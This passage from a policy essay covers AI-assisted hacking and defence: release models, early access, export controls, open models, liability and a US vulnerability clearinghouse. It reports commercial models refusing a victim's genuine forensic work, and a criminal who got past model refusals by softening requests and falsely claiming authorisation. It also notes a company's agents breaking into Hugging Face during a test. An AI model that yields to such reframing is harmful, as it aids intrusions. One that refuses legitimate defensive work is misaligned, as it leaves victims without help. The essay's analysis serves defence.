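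Publishing a model helps attackers more than defenders if defenders find substitutes for it faster. In one of Commey's examples, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, so publication adds about 3.7 times as much to what attackers can do as to what defenders can do. Publication can also help attackers more when they are the ones who find substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

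Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitutes independently. In practice, when a company like Moonshot publishes a strong model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. After that, withholding a similar American model doesn't give sophisticated attackers much of a lead, but it doesn't keep the capability from opportunists either.

Two other assumptions in the baseline probably make publication look safer than it is. The first is that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though anyone determined can remove them. That seems optimistic for hacking, since open models already refuse few technical tasks and modified copies are easy to find. The second is that defenders have more than five times as much reach under open release as under controlled access. But many small organisations wouldn't use a security model just because they could download it.

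The model also leaves out what attackers learn from published fixes. As Commey acknowledges, nobody has measured most of its quantities, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

### Using the months before open models catch up

Programmes such as Glasswing are meant to give vetted defenders time to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before open models catch up, which currently takes them four to seven months.

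Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes in time. Let μ be the rate at which defenders put their protection in place, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute and τ the length of the head start in years:

*P* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's rate for sophisticated attackers and ends the head start when an open model catches up.

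| Average time the defender needs | Open models catch up in four months | Open models catch up in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| About five months | 50% | 63% |
| Two years | 13% | 20% |

The slower defender would have only a 34% chance even if no open model ever caught up, because a sophisticated attacker would often find another substitute first. A longer head start therefore helps an organisation much less if it can't act on that head start.

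The US rules for early access are voluntary. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. A developer may ask the government to judge whether a model passes a classified threshold for cyber skills. The developer may also give the government up to 30 days' access before release and work with it to choose trusted partners for early access. The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

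Thirty days may be enough to learn what a model can do, but organisations in Verizon's data typically took 43 days to fully fix a known exploited flaw.

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the government feared users could bypass the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic announced on 30 June that it had restored worldwide access to Fable. Defenders who relied on these models, including Americans whom the ban wasn't meant to affect, had lost them for more than two weeks.

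Even without such a ban, early access leaves out most organisations. For many of them this hardly matters. A dental practice doesn't need Mythos if the maker of its software has used it and sends out the fixes automatically. The practice is worse off if it depends on a niche program whose maker was too small to be invited. Such programs become more attractive targets when exploits are easy to produce, so the software that most needs early access may be the least likely to get it. Independent researchers and foreign organisations may also have trouble getting access.

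Commey suggests ending defenders' head start only when they have reached particular goals, such as testing fixes, covering open-source components and helping organisations that couldn't install fixes alone. That would be more useful than a fixed date, but a developer can delay only its own release, and its competitors may publish first while it waits.

### Did open models make the Mythos dispute moot?

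While the US restrictions were still in force, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that governments could not stop models like Mythos 5 from spreading. Uren expected everyone to have one on their own computer eventually, and wanted governments to focus on improving security instead of imposing export bans and strict safeguards.

Uren's main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security company OALABS Research obtained the hacker's working files, which showed poor technical habits and included a CV. The hacker often gave vague instructions and let the model work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past these objections by softening the wording and insisting the work was authorised.

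This is good evidence that an unskilled attacker can do real damage, and that safeguards are weak when they judge only the wording of a request. It is weaker evidence about open models, because the hacker used closed ones. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, a freely available model, could have done the same work, but nobody repeated the attacks with it.

Uren also points out that criminal hacking and legitimate testing look the same unless one knows the user's intent. This supports vetting customers, which a company can do with a closed model, at least as well as it supports abandoning limits.

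Uren's prediction has partly come true. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on several of AISI's ranges about five months after Mythos 5 came out. But few people could run it on their own computer, since Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 AI chips for its predecessor, K3, according to Commey. A five-month delay is also useful to a company that can fix flaws as fast as Microsoft, but the dispute over Mythos hardly mattered for a firm that takes two years to install fixes.

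### The break-in that closed models wouldn't analyse

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Commey recounts, the company's staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. They were looking for signs of the intrusion and for passwords and other credentials that needed replacing. The staff first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face hasn't named the providers. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

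Commercial safeguards stopped a victim who submitted genuine evidence, but let through Uren's hacker, a criminal who claimed to have permission. The models and requests may have been quite different, so the two cases don't show that safeguards usually fail in this way. They do show that a filter can seriously hinder defenders without stopping a patient attacker.

One case can show that an open model was useful when closed ones refused, but not how often that happens, how long a provider would have taken to grant an exception, or how much slower the investigation would have been without GLM-5.2. Nobody ran the same investigation with different models. The case is also weak evidence on whether publishing models causes or prevents break-ins, because the attackers were a company's own agents, running with reduced safeguards during a test.

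Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse, but it didn't conclude that commercial services should drop their safeguards. Commey adds that such a model needn't be public, and that providers could instead offer identified responders an emergency mode with detailed records of its use. Either arrangement would have met Hugging Face's need without giving the same model to every amateur. But a small firm is unlikely to have arranged emergency access before its first break-in, whereas it could still download an open model afterwards.

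### Paying for fixes and for failures

Funding maintainers would address the shortage of people who can check reports and fix flaws, and it needn't take enormous sums. By early November, open-source projects had yet to fix roughly 4,500 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If each fix took a programmer two days at $100 an hour, fixing them all would cost about $7 million, not counting the time newcomers need to learn the code.

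Industry has started several schemes of this kind. Besides OpenAI's Patch the Planet, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) lists the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. These three coordinate work on flaws across many projects. The clearest published result still comes from Patch the Planet's first week, and it was encouraging but tiny compared with the number of reports.

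Liability would make software companies pay for some of the harm their flaws cause. Suppose a company could spend $100,000 to prevent a flaw that would cost 1,000 customers $500 each, or $500,000 in total. If the company expected the flaw to cost it only $50,000 in lost sales, it would save money by not preventing it. If it also had to cover a fifth of the customers' losses, the flaw would cost it $150,000, and preventing it would be cheaper.

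The EU is about to try a limited version of this with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and can hold a maker responsible for failing to supply necessary security updates. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it hasn't had any effect yet. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but businesses can't claim for their own losses, so a dental practice that lost a week's income to ransomware couldn't use it. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a business, which protects volunteers from liability but doesn't solve their funding problem.

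Liability could also affect AI developers' decisions. Commey argues that a developer may publish too freely if other people suffer the harm from misuse. A developer that earns money from controlled access may instead restrict its model too much, because other people also suffer the harm from weaker defences.

### The American clearinghouse

The June executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government calls Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with industry. It is meant to check and combine reports of flaws, tell defenders what to fix first, and keep organisations from searching the same software twice. Companies choose whether to take part.

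If Gold Eagle works, it could save maintainers a lot of time by removing duplicate reports, like those in Anthropic's ledger, before volunteers have to read them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on how flaws are reported, told Cybersecurity Dive that this could "convert AI noise into defensive signal". She also thinks that CERT/CC, whose reporting system Gold Eagle uses, has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. If each report took two hours to check, checking every flaw added to the public register in October would take about 210 people working full time.

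Moussouris also warns that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target. An attacker who broke into it would not need to search for flaws. The risk grows as more companies contribute to the clearinghouse, because the store becomes more valuable.

Other experts disagree about how much Gold Eagle is needed. Alex Stamos, now security chief at Corridor, thinks the private sector already does the work well and would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard sees more value in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Those people could include operators of industrial machines who can't install a fix and need some other protection.

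Gold Eagle also depends on companies being willing to share what they find. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former US government security chief, called their participation one of its biggest challenges. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), written that month, noted wide support for renewing the law and advised companies to look for other protection in case Congress didn't act in time.

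At the launch in July, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had begun to collect and rank flaws. It did not say how many flaws Gold Eagle had received, how many of those the makers had fixed, or how long the fixes took. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now, since otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse has helped.
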